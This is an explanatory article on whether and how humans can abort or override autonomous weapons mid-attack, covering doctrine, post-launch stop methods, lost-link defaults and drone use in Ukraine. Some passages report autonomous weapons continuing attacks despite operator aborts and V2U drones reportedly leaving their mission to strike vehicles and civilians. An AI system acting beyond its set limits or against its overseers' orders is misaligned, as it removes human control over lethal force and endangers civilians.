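# Human authority to abort or override autonomous weapons during an attack

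## What does it mean to abort an attack, and who can order it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that detects incoming missiles and aircraft and fires on them without operator input. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. So far, armed forces have used such systems mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) expects better sensors and machine learning to widen the range of targets and of places where these systems are used.

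An abort order is a human instruction to stop an engagement that has already begun. A person who has launched or activated a weapon may want to stop the attack after seeing something new, such as a bus on the road or a friendly aircraft on the radar. Whether the order has any effect depends first on how far the attack has progressed.

### From detection to impact

Soldiers call the whole series of steps the "detect-to-engage sequence" or the "kill chain". It starts when a sensor picks up an object, which a person or a computer then has to identify. *FM 3-01*, the US Army's manual for air and missile defense, lists signs that may justify calling an aircraft hostile: it begins to attack, it takes up an attack posture, or it fails to return the right identification code. Intervening at this stage is easy because a person only has to correct a label.

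The next stage is selection, which starts the engagement proper. The engagement runs from selecting a target to the weapon's effect on it. Sari argues that in military practice selection is a gradual narrowing, in which people and machines eliminate candidates until a target remains. With an autonomous weapon, an operator might choose the category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the machine might then find the individual vehicle. A person who wants to stop the attack could therefore be objecting to the machine's choice of a particular truck, or to an earlier human choice to attack trucks at all.

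Then someone authorizes the attack. In what the US Army calls centralized control, the unit with the launcher must ask a higher headquarters for permission before it engages, so a commander there can prevent an attack by refusing. In decentralized control, the headquarters watches and steps in only when it sees a need to, so the commander has to notice a problem and speak up in time.

Aborting an attack means not firing or, once the weapon has been released, stopping or diverting it in flight. The time available after release varies widely. A guided bomb dropped from medium altitude may be in the air for about half a minute. If it is an ordinary bomb that steers to preset satellite coordinates, release is its point of no return, the moment after which nobody can stop or divert it. Other weapons keep a link to their operator for part or all of the flight, which moves that moment closer to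 impact, but once the weapon hits, an abort order can only prevent further shots.

### Three degrees of human involvement

The usual vocabulary comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive classifies weapons by the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and hardly at all by how sophisticated the technology is.

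A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human has selected, though it may guide itself to them. A standard example is the heat-seeking AIM-9 air-to-air missile, first used in combat in 1958, which steers itself to an aircraft the pilot has chosen.

An operator-supervised weapon can select and engage targets by itself while a human watches and can stop it. The Patriot air defense system has worked this way since the 1980s. It has an automatic mode for raids too large for a crew to handle target by target. The crew can retake control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

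A fully autonomous weapon finds and attacks its target with no human involved after activation. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile as an example. A ship fired it along a bearing toward an enemy vessel. If the missile found nothing at the end of its flight, it searched by radar the area the vessel could have reached in the meantime. The Navy fielded the missile in the early 1980s, never used it in combat, and has since retired it. The paper also cites the CAPTOR mine, which sat anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. The mine fits the definition well, although Directive 3000.09 excludes mines from its scope.

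Of these three categories, only the middle one requires by definition that a person be able to stop the weapon, so the categories are not a scale of how stoppable a weapon is. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target but may not be able to call the weapon back. A fire-and-forget missile, for example, completes the attack alone once fired. US policy does not require every weapon to fall into the middle category. CNAS notes that some readers of the directive wrongly think it requires a human able to intervene throughout the engagement.

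The boundaries between these categories are also less clear than the definitions suggest. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the legal and policy website Just Security, gives the example of a drone swarm launched at a formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the original human selection still covers what it is doing.

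The operator's role also depends on how a military chooses to use a weapon. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises and can step in. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator in practice makes the final decision to engage or abort once the drone has found a possible target. Used this way, the drone is semi-autonomous rather than operator-supervised.

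### What the orders to stop actually stop

*Multiservice Brevity Codes*, an older list of radio code words that the US military services share, defines "abort" broadly as a call to cease an action, attack, event or mission. Two related ideas are distinct from it.

An override is a decision by one party, human or machine, that replaces the other's decision. Unlike an abort order, which can only stop an attack, an override can also start one. A person who halts a weapon's attack has overridden it, and so has a person who orders the weapon to attack after its software has declined to.

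Deactivation means switching off a weapon, or its automatic mode, so that it starts no new attacks. It may not stop an attack already under way. When a crew takes a Patriot battery out of automatic mode, for example, the crew decides on the next launch, but changing the mode does not by itself stop an interceptor already in the air.

Air defense doctrine deals with that separate problem directly, because air defenders often have missiles in flight when they learn that something is wrong. *FM 3-01* (2020) sets out several fire control orders, commands that direct or inhibit firing case by case. Three of them concern stopping, but the everyday meanings of their names don't reliably indicate what happens to the missile.

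| Order | What the unit must do | Missile already in flight | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold fire | Stop firing (an emergency order) | Must be kept from intercepting, if technically possible | Protect friendly aircraft; avoid hitting neutral ones |
| Cease fire, also called cease engagement | Stop the firing sequence against one target; may keep tracking it | May go on to intercept | Keep two or more weapon systems from engaging the same target |
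| Engage hold (Patriot and THAAD only) | Prevent automatic engagement of one target | May go on to intercept | Avoid a redundant second engagement |

THAAD is the Army's high-altitude missile defense system. Of the three orders, only "hold fire" is a full abort order, because only it applies to a missile already in the air. "Cease fire" prevents further launches but lets that missile continue, and is meant for cases where the target is a proper one and the first shot should hit it. People outside the field would probably expect the two orders to do the same thing. If an officer realizes that the target is an airliner and orders "cease fire", the missile will continue toward it.

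A "hold fire" order requires stopping the missile only if that is technically possible. The order's effect therefore depends on what the equipment can do after launch, which differs widely between weapons.

"Weapons hold" can be confused with "hold fire," which interrupts an engagement that has already started. Weapons hold is a standing status that limits which engagements may start in an area for a period of time. Under it, units may fire only in self-defense or on orders from proper higher authority.

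### Who may say stop

The operator has the most direct access to the weapon, watching the screen and having whatever control the designers provided. With the Altius, as its maker describes it, or a Patriot in automatic mode, the operator is also most likely to see a problem first.

The commander who authorized the strike is above the operator in the chain of command. In US terms, this commander holds engagement authority, the power to permit an engagement decision, which belongs to the joint force commander and can be delegated. Orders that inhibit firing pass down the same chain as the order to engage. The US definition of rules of engagement covers when forces may continue combat as well as when they may begin it. A commander's permission can therefore lapse or be withdrawn after the first shot.

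A battery commander may receive an order to stop from someone outside the service that owns the weapon. Army officers command Army air defense units, but the area air defense commander, who is often from a different service, controls the airspace they fire into for the whole force. The Army posts fire control officers beside whoever holds engagement authority, partly to prevent fire on friendly forces.

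Small drones and rockets arrive too quickly for a request to pass through several headquarters, so the Army delegates authority over engagements by its short-range units to the lowest level that the rules allow. If a unit loses all communication with its headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility for firing and for holding fire. The manual calls this "autonomous operations", a confusing term here because it refers to a human commander acting alone rather than to an autonomous weapon. Under Army doctrine, commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it.

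Aircraft striking close to friendly troops work under a third kind of authority. A joint terminal attack controller, usually on the ground with the troops, describes the target, confirms that the crew has found the right one, and clears the aircraft to release its weapons. Under US procedure, the controller must abort an attack if the aircraft is not lined up on the correct target, if friendly troops appear to be in danger, or if the crew's safety requires it. The controller must also keep watching the target area for changes, including civilians entering it. Under the loosest form of control, a crew may attack repeatedly on one clearance, and the controller can then stop an attack only by calling an abort.

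Anyone on the radio channel can call an abort, but only the controller, who must be qualified, can clear the weapons. Once a pilot announces the start of an attack run, everyone else is supposed to stay silent until the controller has either cleared the weapons or aborted. The exception is that anyone who thinks an abort is necessary should call one. This rule makes sense if wrongly aborting a pass delays the attack by a few minutes and wrongly completing one kills people on your own side. It also assumes that a crew in the cockpit will hear the call, understand it and comply.

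### Two ways to disagree

With an autonomous weapon, that last assumption can fail in two ways. Both can occur with a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target. Because it circles first, some time can pass between the decision to attack and the impact.

Suppose a drone is circling above a road. Its operator picks out a military truck and orders the attack. As the drone begins its dive, a minibus pulls up beside the truck. The operator orders an abort, but the drone continues its attack.

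An order to abort may fail for several reasons. The drone may be past its point of no return. The order may never reach it. Just Security describes earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 as able to pursue a selected target even after losing the data connection. Or the order may arrive in time, but the software is designed to continue the attack anyway under certain conditions. The first two are problems of timing and communication, which engineers can reduce. The third is a dispute about authority, in which a decision made by the people who wrote the software months earlier overrides that of the person monitoring the attack.

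The roles can also be reversed. In a machine-initiated abort, the drone's software detects the minibus and breaks off the dive by itself. A human might then order the drone to attack anyway, either because the operator believes the minibus is empty or because the commander believes the truck is about to fire on a village.

Simple forms of machine refusal are already familiar. Older autonomous weapons compare what their sensors detect with a library of approved targets and, according to CNAS, will not start an attack on anything outside it. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area should also break it off or check with its operator. Neither mechanism requires the machine to weigh danger to civilians, as a drone would have to do if it declined to strike because of the minibus. An operator would have more reason to dispute that kind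 of judgment.

Some designs leave little room for either dispute. If a drone waits for its operator's decision before diving, as the Altius reportedly does, there is no attack to abort until a person approves one. Russia's V2U is at the other extreme. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed this loitering munition in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible. An operator who had second thoughts in those conditions could not send it an order to abort.

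The rule from close air support would settle both disputes about the drone above the road in favor of whoever says stop, and the drone would circle again if it had the fuel. That seems sensible when the truck can wait. But when a Patriot crew is defending a city from an incoming ballistic missile, wrongly aborting an interceptor also gets people killed, whether a person aborts it or it aborts itself.

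## How can a weapon be stopped after it has been launched?

Armed forces can end an engagement early in five ways: withholding the weapon, making it break off and circle, diverting it to another point, making its warhead safe, or destroying it in flight. Few weapons offer more than one or two of these after launch. Most of the public information comes from manufacturers and military documents, which describe each function's purpose but give no figures on how often it works.

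### The five methods

Withholding release is the most reliable method, because it needs only a working channel between the person who orders the stop and the person who controls the trigger. The weapon stays on its launcher, ready for another target. The radio call "abort" can mean withholding release, according to the Wikipedia article *Multiservice tactical brevity code*.

An air defense crew can also withhold later shots, depending on the firing method it chose in advance. The U.S. Army manual *FM 3-01* describes several methods. In "shoot-look-shoot", the crew checks the result of one shot before taking the next, so it has a chance to stop. In a "salvo", two missiles leave different launchers almost together, so there is no such chance. "Ripple" fire spaces the shots at set intervals, and a Patriot crew may drop the second shot to deal with a more urgent threat. Presumably it could also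 drop that shot if it learned that the first was a mistake.

Some weapons require another human action before they can explode. According to Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System*, the Switchblade family of loitering munitions has an arming sequence that a person must complete, which also confirms the target. An operator who has doubts can leave the sequence incomplete.

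A weapon can break off an attack by abandoning its approach and flying on. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade 600, calls this "wave-off". It says that an operator who sees non-combatants near the target can abort at any time, then attack the same target or a different one. Wave-off needs a link to the operator, enough battery power to keep flying and enough time to turn away. Afterwards the munition is still in the air with its warhead, so the operator still has to decide where it will come down.

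Diverting a weapon means sending it to another target or to empty ground. Someone must still be able to steer it or send it new coordinates, and it must have enough fuel or height to get there. It will normally explode at the new location unless it has a way to make the warhead safe.

Disarming a weapon in flight prevents its warhead from exploding, but the weapon still crashes with the explosive on board. ExecutiveGov (2022) reported that the US Army wanted this function in its Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System, a loitering munition small enough for one soldier to carry. The Army also wanted the controller to be able to loiter, abort, redirect, arm and manually detonate the missile. Disarming requires a communications link and a fuze that still responds. AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600* lists a munition weight of 15 kilograms and a top speed above 160 kilometers an hour, so even a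 disarmed one could kill someone it hit.

Self-destruction breaks up the weapon before it reaches the target. If an operator has to trigger it, as with the Army's manual detonation requirement, it depends on the communications link. An automatic version needs no outside input. The U.S. Army's *Need for Speed* describes the XM1211, a 30-millimeter anti-drone round that bursts when it senses a drone nearby and also has a self-destruct function. That function limits the danger from a round that misses, but a gunner who recognizes a friendly drone after firing cannot use it to save the drone.

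### Which weapons people can still stop

Nobody can recall an artillery shell or an unguided bomb once it has been fired or released, because it has no receiver and no means of steering.

Even sophisticated weapons can be impractical to stop after launch. CNAS describes the CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It releases 40 small munitions, each of which uses its own sensors to find and attack an armored vehicle. Human judgment has to come before the drop because the munitions strike within seconds of leaving the dispenser, and CNAS calculates that human control over each one would take 40 operators, each watching one munition and ready to abort it.

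A laser-guided bomb is easier to stop, although it usually has no data link. It steers toward a spot of laser light that someone in an aircraft or on the ground keeps on the target. If a bus appears, that person can move the spot to empty ground and the bomb will follow. The laser needs a clear line of sight, and the new spot must be within the bomb's reach, which shrinks as the bomb falls. Switching the laser off works less well, because the bomb keeps falling without guidance and may still land close to the original target.

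Cruise missiles vary the most in how they can be controlled after launch. The Block IV version of the land-attack Tomahawk, which entered the US fleet in 2004, has a two-way satellite link. According to *Tomahawk* (2025), a page from NAVAIR, the Navy command that buys the missile, controllers can redirect it in flight to any of 15 preset alternative targets or to any GPS coordinates. The missile can also loiter over an area and send back pictures from an onboard camera.

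The Navy and the manufacturer have demonstrated these functions together in a test. A destroyer launched a Tomahawk that photographed battle damage, sent the image to fleet headquarters and then circled to await instructions (Raytheon, 2015). Controllers in Bahrain gave it a new aim point on a Navy test range. The test is good evidence that a distant headquarters can redirect the missile, though it was planned and had a working satellite connection.

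*Modern, mature, powerful*, published by Raytheon's parent company, RTX, says the missile can fly 1,000 miles and loiter for hours. At about 900 kilometers an hour, a 1,000-mile flight takes nearly an hour and fifty minutes. Commanders could change their minds for most of that time, but neither the Navy nor RTX says how long before impact the last change must be made. Both describe sending the missile to a new destination, but not bringing it back.

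The European Storm Shadow also has a long range, 550 kilometers, but UK Defence Journal reports that nobody can redirect it or change its target information after launch. Flying that far at an airliner's speed would take more than half an hour. If the crew learned a minute after launch that the target was a shelter, they could do nothing to stop the missile. It checks the target area with a thermal camera before its final dive, but it acts on the result without human input.

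A two-way link has drawbacks, which helps explain why designers leave it out. CNAS cites LOCAAS, a small autonomous missile that the United States developed to hunt for mobile missile launchers across 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but defense leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. A link would have let an operator check the missile's targets, but it would also have raised the cost and created a new vulnerability.

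Operators can call off some loitering munitions after launch by using a wave-off function. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit P-40, Budget Line Item Justification* (2022) says that the operator of the Army's small loitering munition can wave it off or redirect it before impact. Defense Advancement's description of the Switchblade says an attack can be cancelled "within seconds of impact". These sources support the claim that the function exists, but they don't show how often operators succeed with it in combat.

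Army Technology's *US Army seeks suicide drone loitering munitions* describes an Army requirement under which the operator designates a target and fires, and then does not have to do anything more. The operator may still abort, but the attack goes ahead unless someone acts, so it can continue simply because the operator is distracted or unsure.

Battery life limits how many times an operator can break off an attack and try again. AeroVironment lists the Switchblade 600's cruising speed as about 104 kilometers an hour and its endurance as about 40 minutes. A flight to a target 40 kilometers away would use roughly 23 minutes, leaving 17 for searching, attacking, breaking off and trying again. Seapower's *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munitions* reports 20 percent more endurance for the Block 2 version, which would leave about 25 minutes at the same speed. Smaller munitions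 allow much less time. The U.S. Army's *Army develops critical components for Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System* described one candidate in 2016 that had a little over ten minutes of battery life in total.

Whether a crew can stop an air defense interceptor after launch depends on how the missile finds its target. According to *FM 3-01*, one Patriot missile, the guidance enhanced missile, needs commands from the ground radar for the whole engagement. Another, the PAC-3, needs them only during the middle of its flight and then homes in by itself. A crew should therefore be able to influence the guidance enhanced missile for longer, although this is an inference from how the missiles work, not a published abort limit. The shoulder-fired Stinger is fire-and-forget, so a soldier who has fired one at a friendly helicopter cannot stop it.

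Close-in guns are easy to stop, but rounds they have already fired can't be recalled. One example is the Army's land-based Phalanx, which fires streams of 20-millimeter rounds at incoming rockets and mortar shells. As with other short-range air defenses, the crew usually decides whether to stop firing.

| Weapon | How people can stop it after launch | Last chance | What must still work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
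| Unguided shell or bomb | They cannot | Firing or release | Nothing helps after release |
| Laser-guided bomb | Move the laser spot to safer ground | Seconds before impact | Laser, line of sight, steering |
| Tomahawk Block IV or V | Send it elsewhere or make it loiter | No published limit | Satellite link, navigation, fuel |
| Storm Shadow | They cannot | Launch | Nothing helps after launch |
| Loitering munition with wave-off | Break off, circle, redirect | Seconds before impact, according to trade press | Link, battery, steering |
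| Patriot interceptor | Possibly through radar commands | Varies with the type of missile | Radar and uplink |
| Stinger | They cannot | Launch | Nothing helps after launch |
| Close-in gun | Stop firing further rounds | Separate for each round | Gun controls |

### A worked example of the point of no return

The last seconds before impact may be plenty of time to stop a weapon or none at all. The example below uses round numbers and assumed reaction times, not measurements from a real weapon.

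Two munitions are each 1,500 meters from a target when a minibus drives up beside it. One is approaching at 50 meters a second, slightly faster than the top speed AeroVironment lists for the Switchblade 600, and is 30 seconds from impact. The other is approaching at 250 meters a second, a typical speed for a subsonic cruise missile, and is 6 seconds from impact.

Suppose the operator needs 3 seconds to notice the minibus and 4 to decide. The abort order then takes 1 second to reach the munition, which needs 2 more to turn far enough away.

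| Time left after each step | 50 meters a second | 250 meters a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minibus appears | 30 s | 6 s |
| Operator notices it (3 s) | 27 s | 3 s |
| Operator decides (4 s) | 23 s | 1 s too late |
| Order arrives (1 s) | 22 s | 2 s too late |
| Munition turns away (2 s) | 20 s | 4 s too late |

The operator of the slow munition has 20 seconds to spare. The fast munition hits while its operator is still deciding.

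Under the same assumptions, the steps take 10 seconds in total, so there is time to stop the attack only if the minibus appears while the slow munition is at least 500 meters away or the fast one is at least 2,500 meters away.

The point of no return comes later than that. It depends only on the time the order takes to arrive and the munition takes to turn. In this example that is 3 seconds, or 150 meters for the slow munition and 750 for the fast one. The extra time helps only an operator who has already decided to abort, because one who has just seen the minibus still needs time to decide. A manufacturer could therefore be right that its weapon can break off seconds before impact, even though an alert operator could still fail to stop it.

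Consulting a commander affects the result more than small differences in reaction time do. If the operator first spends 20 seconds getting permission, the total rises to 30 seconds. The slow munition has no margin left, and the fast one would have to be 7,500 meters away when the minibus appeared. Having both a commander's approval and a late chance to abort requires a slow weapon, a long approach or a commander who has delegated the decision.

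A weapon may speed up as it dives, and one with a large warhead has to move farther away before people near the target are safe. Both would mean the operator has to abort earlier. If the munition can circle, the operator can delay the final approach until the road is clear.

### What it costs to stop

A diverted weapon still has to land somewhere safe. If controllers send a Tomahawk away from a building found to be full of civilians, they need to know that the new coordinates are empty. A crew guiding a weapon with a laser spot has only a few seconds to find open ground, perhaps in the middle of a town. Missiles sometimes land in unintended places even without an abort. Binnie, in *MBDA cruise missile falls short in Iraq*, reported that a Storm Shadow (called SCALP in French service) had apparently failed to reach its target in northern Iraq. An unplanned diversion could also put a live warhead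 somewhere nobody intended.

Disarming the warhead lowers the immediate danger, but the explosive is still there after the crash, and a farmer or a child may find it before a disposal team does. Detonating the weapon in the air avoids most of that problem but scatters fragments over whatever is below. Warhead fragments remain dangerous after the detonation, and *FM 3-01* counts their travel and impact as part of an air defense engagement.

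Price matters far less than the lives an abort can save, but it also gives designers a reason to prefer weapons that can try again. NAVAIR puts a Block V Tomahawk at about $3.64 million, and the missile is lost if it is diverted into an empty field. The Army's 2022 budget document lists its small loitering munition at roughly $53,000 a round. If the operator waves it off and it later hits a proper target, the abort uses only battery power.

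The most serious danger of aborting an attack is that the threat remains. A truck that escapes may fire its rockets an hour later, and an incoming ballistic missile can hit within seconds. Air defenders use a "keep-out altitude", the lowest height at which an interception still protects a defended place from the weapon's effects. A Patriot crew that aborts its first interceptor must get a second one to the missile above that height, and there may not be time.

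Planning can reduce some of these drawbacks. A crew that has picked an empty field before the attack can send the weapon there as soon as somebody says stop. Otherwise, the crew has to find a safe place in the same few seconds available for deciding whether to abort.

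## What should a weapon do when it cannot hear its operator?

The wave-off function on a loitering munition works only if the operator's order reaches the weapon. During a lost link, the weapon and its operator can no longer communicate, and the operator often loses the video along with the controls. An operator without video wouldn't know if a minibus pulled up beside the target, and couldn't call off the attack anyway.

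### Why links fail

Radio signals weaken with distance, and hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block them. A drone is more likely to lose its signal as it attacks, because it descends and can drop behind a ridge or a row of houses. Weather can also break the connection, according to Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026).

In Ukraine, both armies jam each other's drones by transmitting enough radio noise to drown out the signal. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that cover 200 to 300 meters around a valuable piece of equipment, and larger ones with a much longer reach. A drone flying at 50 meters a second crosses 300 meters in 6 seconds, so a portable jammer cuts the link just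 before impact, when a late abort would matter most.

A working link can also be slow. CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the difficulties drone pilots face. For the slow munition in the earlier example, increasing the delay from 1 second to 3 would move the point of no return from 150 to 250 meters out.

Some drones trail a fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia is testing a cable-guided version of the Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone. While the cable is intact, the operator can see the target and change course. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* notes that long cables add weight and reduce the explosive load and flight time. The Molniyas now in mass production rely on software that finishes the attack on its own.

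### What silence should mean

A weapon that has lost its link receives neither "stop" nor "continue", so its designers have to decide beforehand what it will do.

| Default after losing the link | What it requires | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue to a target a human approved | A sensor that can keep hold of the target | Nobody can respond to civilians who arrive after the approval |
| Return | Fuel, and navigation without outside help | A live warhead flies back toward friendly troops |
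| Circle and wait | Fuel, and a link that is likely to come back | The enemy shoots it down, or it runs out of fuel |
| End the attack | A safe place to crash, or a way to disarm | The target escapes and explosives may lie where they fall |
| Search and attack within set limits | Reliable recognition of targets | The software attacks something no person would have approved |

A weapon's range rules out some of these defaults. A Switchblade 600 that has flown 40 kilometers can circle for a while but does not have enough battery left to fly back. Designers can also combine defaults, for example by having a weapon circle for five minutes and then crash in an empty field.

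An enemy with a jammer can trigger whatever response the designers chose for a lost link. If drones return home or crash, a jammer protects a tank very well. If they continue the attack, jamming does little to protect the tank once a drone has locked on, but it still blocks the operator's abort order, which was the last chance to spare a minibus parked next to the tank.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not choose new targets after losing communications. The weapon could still finish an attack on a target that an authorized operator had already selected. The 2023 revision dropped that requirement but kept the rule that a weapon must break off or get further input from its operator when an attack overruns its limits. A weapon that has lost its link cannot get that input, so it must break off the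 attack.

### How drones in Ukraine finish attacks alone

Most of the combat evidence concerns the first default in the table. Russia and Ukraine have been working on it since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. A pilot flies a drone toward the target, finds the target on the video and locks the software onto its image. The drone then steers itself the rest of the way, with or without a signal.

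Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with this kind of software in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. By November 2025, it had introduced dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones, according to Pavlov and Hunder's Reuters report, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025). Medium-range winged drones followed in 2026, according to Trench Art. The change seems to be recent on long-range drones too. CSIS described the final approach of the Lyutyi, which Ukraine has used against Russian oil refineries, as mainly manual. The defense ministry now describes long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for that stage, in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

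Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers told CSIS that self-guidance raises the share of successful drone strikes from 10 to 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. These figures are estimates, partly from companies that sell the software, and skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand. Even if the true gain is half as large, an army short of soldiers would be very reluctant to give up self-guidance.

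Operators can sometimes still intervene after lock-on, but only while the link lasts. With the VGI-9, a widely used guidance kit, the pilot can make small corrections to the drone's path, for instance toward thinner armor, which is much less control than being able to call off the attack. With the LITAVR, a Ukrainian drone that attacks other drones, the pilot can still control thrust or detonate it remotely. Another Ukrainian kit, the ZIR, locks on from 1,000 meters away. If a drone using it flies at 50 meters a second and loses its link right after locking on, nobody can stop it for the last 20 seconds, and its point of no return is 1,000 meters from the target instead of 150.

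The human approval given beforehand can be imprecise. A Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, told Pavlov and Hunder that he can mark a point from two or three kilometers away and the system will adjust to the car by itself. He or the reporters described a recent target as what "appeared to be" a tank. At that distance, the person chooses roughly where to strike and leaves the software to select the object.

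The Molniya's software is cruder. It follows a moving shape that stands out from the background and does not distinguish a military truck from a bus, so it has no basis for aborting an attack on its own when civilians appear. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. CSIS found that every version in mass production has basic AI functions as standard.

### Drones with no link at all

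Russia's V2U drone can choose its own targets. Kohanets reported in June 2025, in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, that operators of early versions could still take manual control through a mobile phone connection. V2Us recovered that summer contained modems, but those recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication, which made them impossible to jam and also impossible to call off. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites one observer's estimate that V2Us were already making 30 to 50 flights a day in May 2025.

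In the most worrying case from that month, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as evidence that the drones chose the target themselves. That may be right, but V2Us recovered in the following weeks still had modems, so a human could conceivably have directed the attack. The evidence would be much stronger if the drones had been the later version.

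Analysts also disagree about whether to call the V2U fully autonomous. The Russian study concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, while CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published a few months later, states that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest. Under either label, a drone without a receiver cannot receive an abort order.

Ukraine may have tried something similar earlier. The only source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who says that ten drones with no link to an operator searched for and attacked Russian soldiers around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, people learned that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers"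 and a truck only by sending other drones afterwards.

### Interceptors that don't wait for approval

The balance of risks is different for interceptor drones, which attack other drones in the air. Intercepting the wrong target may bring down a friendly drone and drop debris, and the harm could be far worse if the target were a crewed aircraft. But failing to intercept can let a long-range drone such as the Shahed hit an apartment block.

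The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Human vs. Machine* describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor as able to find and destroy incoming drones under preset rules, without a human approving each intercept. It argues that requiring approval every time during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Shrinking reaction times support that argument. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile air defense crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. By comparison, the operator in the earlier example needed seven seconds to notice a minibus and decide.

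UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defense ministry bans fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. An Octopus working as The Cipher Brief describes it would seem to break that rule, unless general supervision counts as verification. For newer technology, 24 Канал's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that 95 percent of the process from launch to kill is automated, which leaves room for a human check but doesn't prove that there is one.

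A supervisor who noticed a mistake could presumably stop further Octopus launches, but would be much less likely to save an aircraft that an interceptor was already chasing, with a fraction of a second left.

### Limits set in advance

Even if nobody can send a stop order during an attack, people can limit before launch where the weapon may attack, how long it may search, what types of target it may hit and how many attacks it may make. Jamming the operator's link does not remove these limits, because they are stored on the weapon.

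The time limit comes closest to a stop order, since it ends the attack without anyone having to act. It also limits how much can change after planners check the area. Suppose they find no civilian traffic on a road and give a drone 20 minutes to hunt for military trucks there. A bus traveling at 60 kilometers an hour covers a kilometer a minute, so it could be 20 kilometers away during the check and still reach the road before the time runs out. With a 5-minute limit, it would have to start within 5 kilometers, an area one-sixteenth as large.

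A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage from one mistake, but it has to cover the whole group, because seven drones allowed one attack each can still make the same mistake seven times.

Limits on target type depend on what the software can recognize. The ZIR can identify minivans and civilian cars as well as tanks, so its users could in principle exclude the minivans and cars. But soldiers also drive civilian cars, and a label such as "truck" does not show who is inside.

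None of these limits helps when something unexpected changes. The soldiers beside the truck may surrender, friendly troops may capture it, or a ceasefire may begin ten minutes into the search. A person with a working link could call off the attack at once, but without a link the drone would still attack, because the area, time and type of vehicle would all still be within its limits.

Commanders also need to know that the weapon keeps to its limits. If the V2U account from May 2025 is accurate, those drones could deviate from their mission plan. Checking afterwards is also difficult because a weapon with little or no data link may leave no video or operator log, as Small Wars Journal points out.

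### False orders to stop

If an operator can stop a weapon over a communications link, an enemy can try to stop it by sending a false abort order. In close air support, anyone may call an abort, and this rule works partly because the pilot can ask the caller to explain. A drone that obeyed every abort order it received would be easy to defend against, so it has to authenticate each order, meaning check that it comes from someone entitled to give it. This check becomes more important as the weapon becomes easier to stop.

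If the weapon's check on incoming orders is too loose, forged orders get through. A check that is too strict may reject a real order that arrived damaged, or one from an infantry officer who can see a minibus in danger but has no authority over that drone. Giving more people the power to stop a weapon makes it more likely that one of them will notice a problem in time, but it also gives the military more credentials to protect.

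US policy has moved toward addressing the risk of false abort commands. The 2012 directive referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) refers to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The newer wording fits a false abort better, because an enemy who sends one stops the weapon without taking control of it.

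Authenticating abort orders doesn't help if the weapon aborts whenever it loses its link, because an enemy can then stop the attack by jamming the link instead of forging an order. A military that wants its weapons to obey genuine aborts and resist false ones has to solve both forgery and jamming. Fielded drones mostly continue the attack when they lose the link, which avoids both problems.

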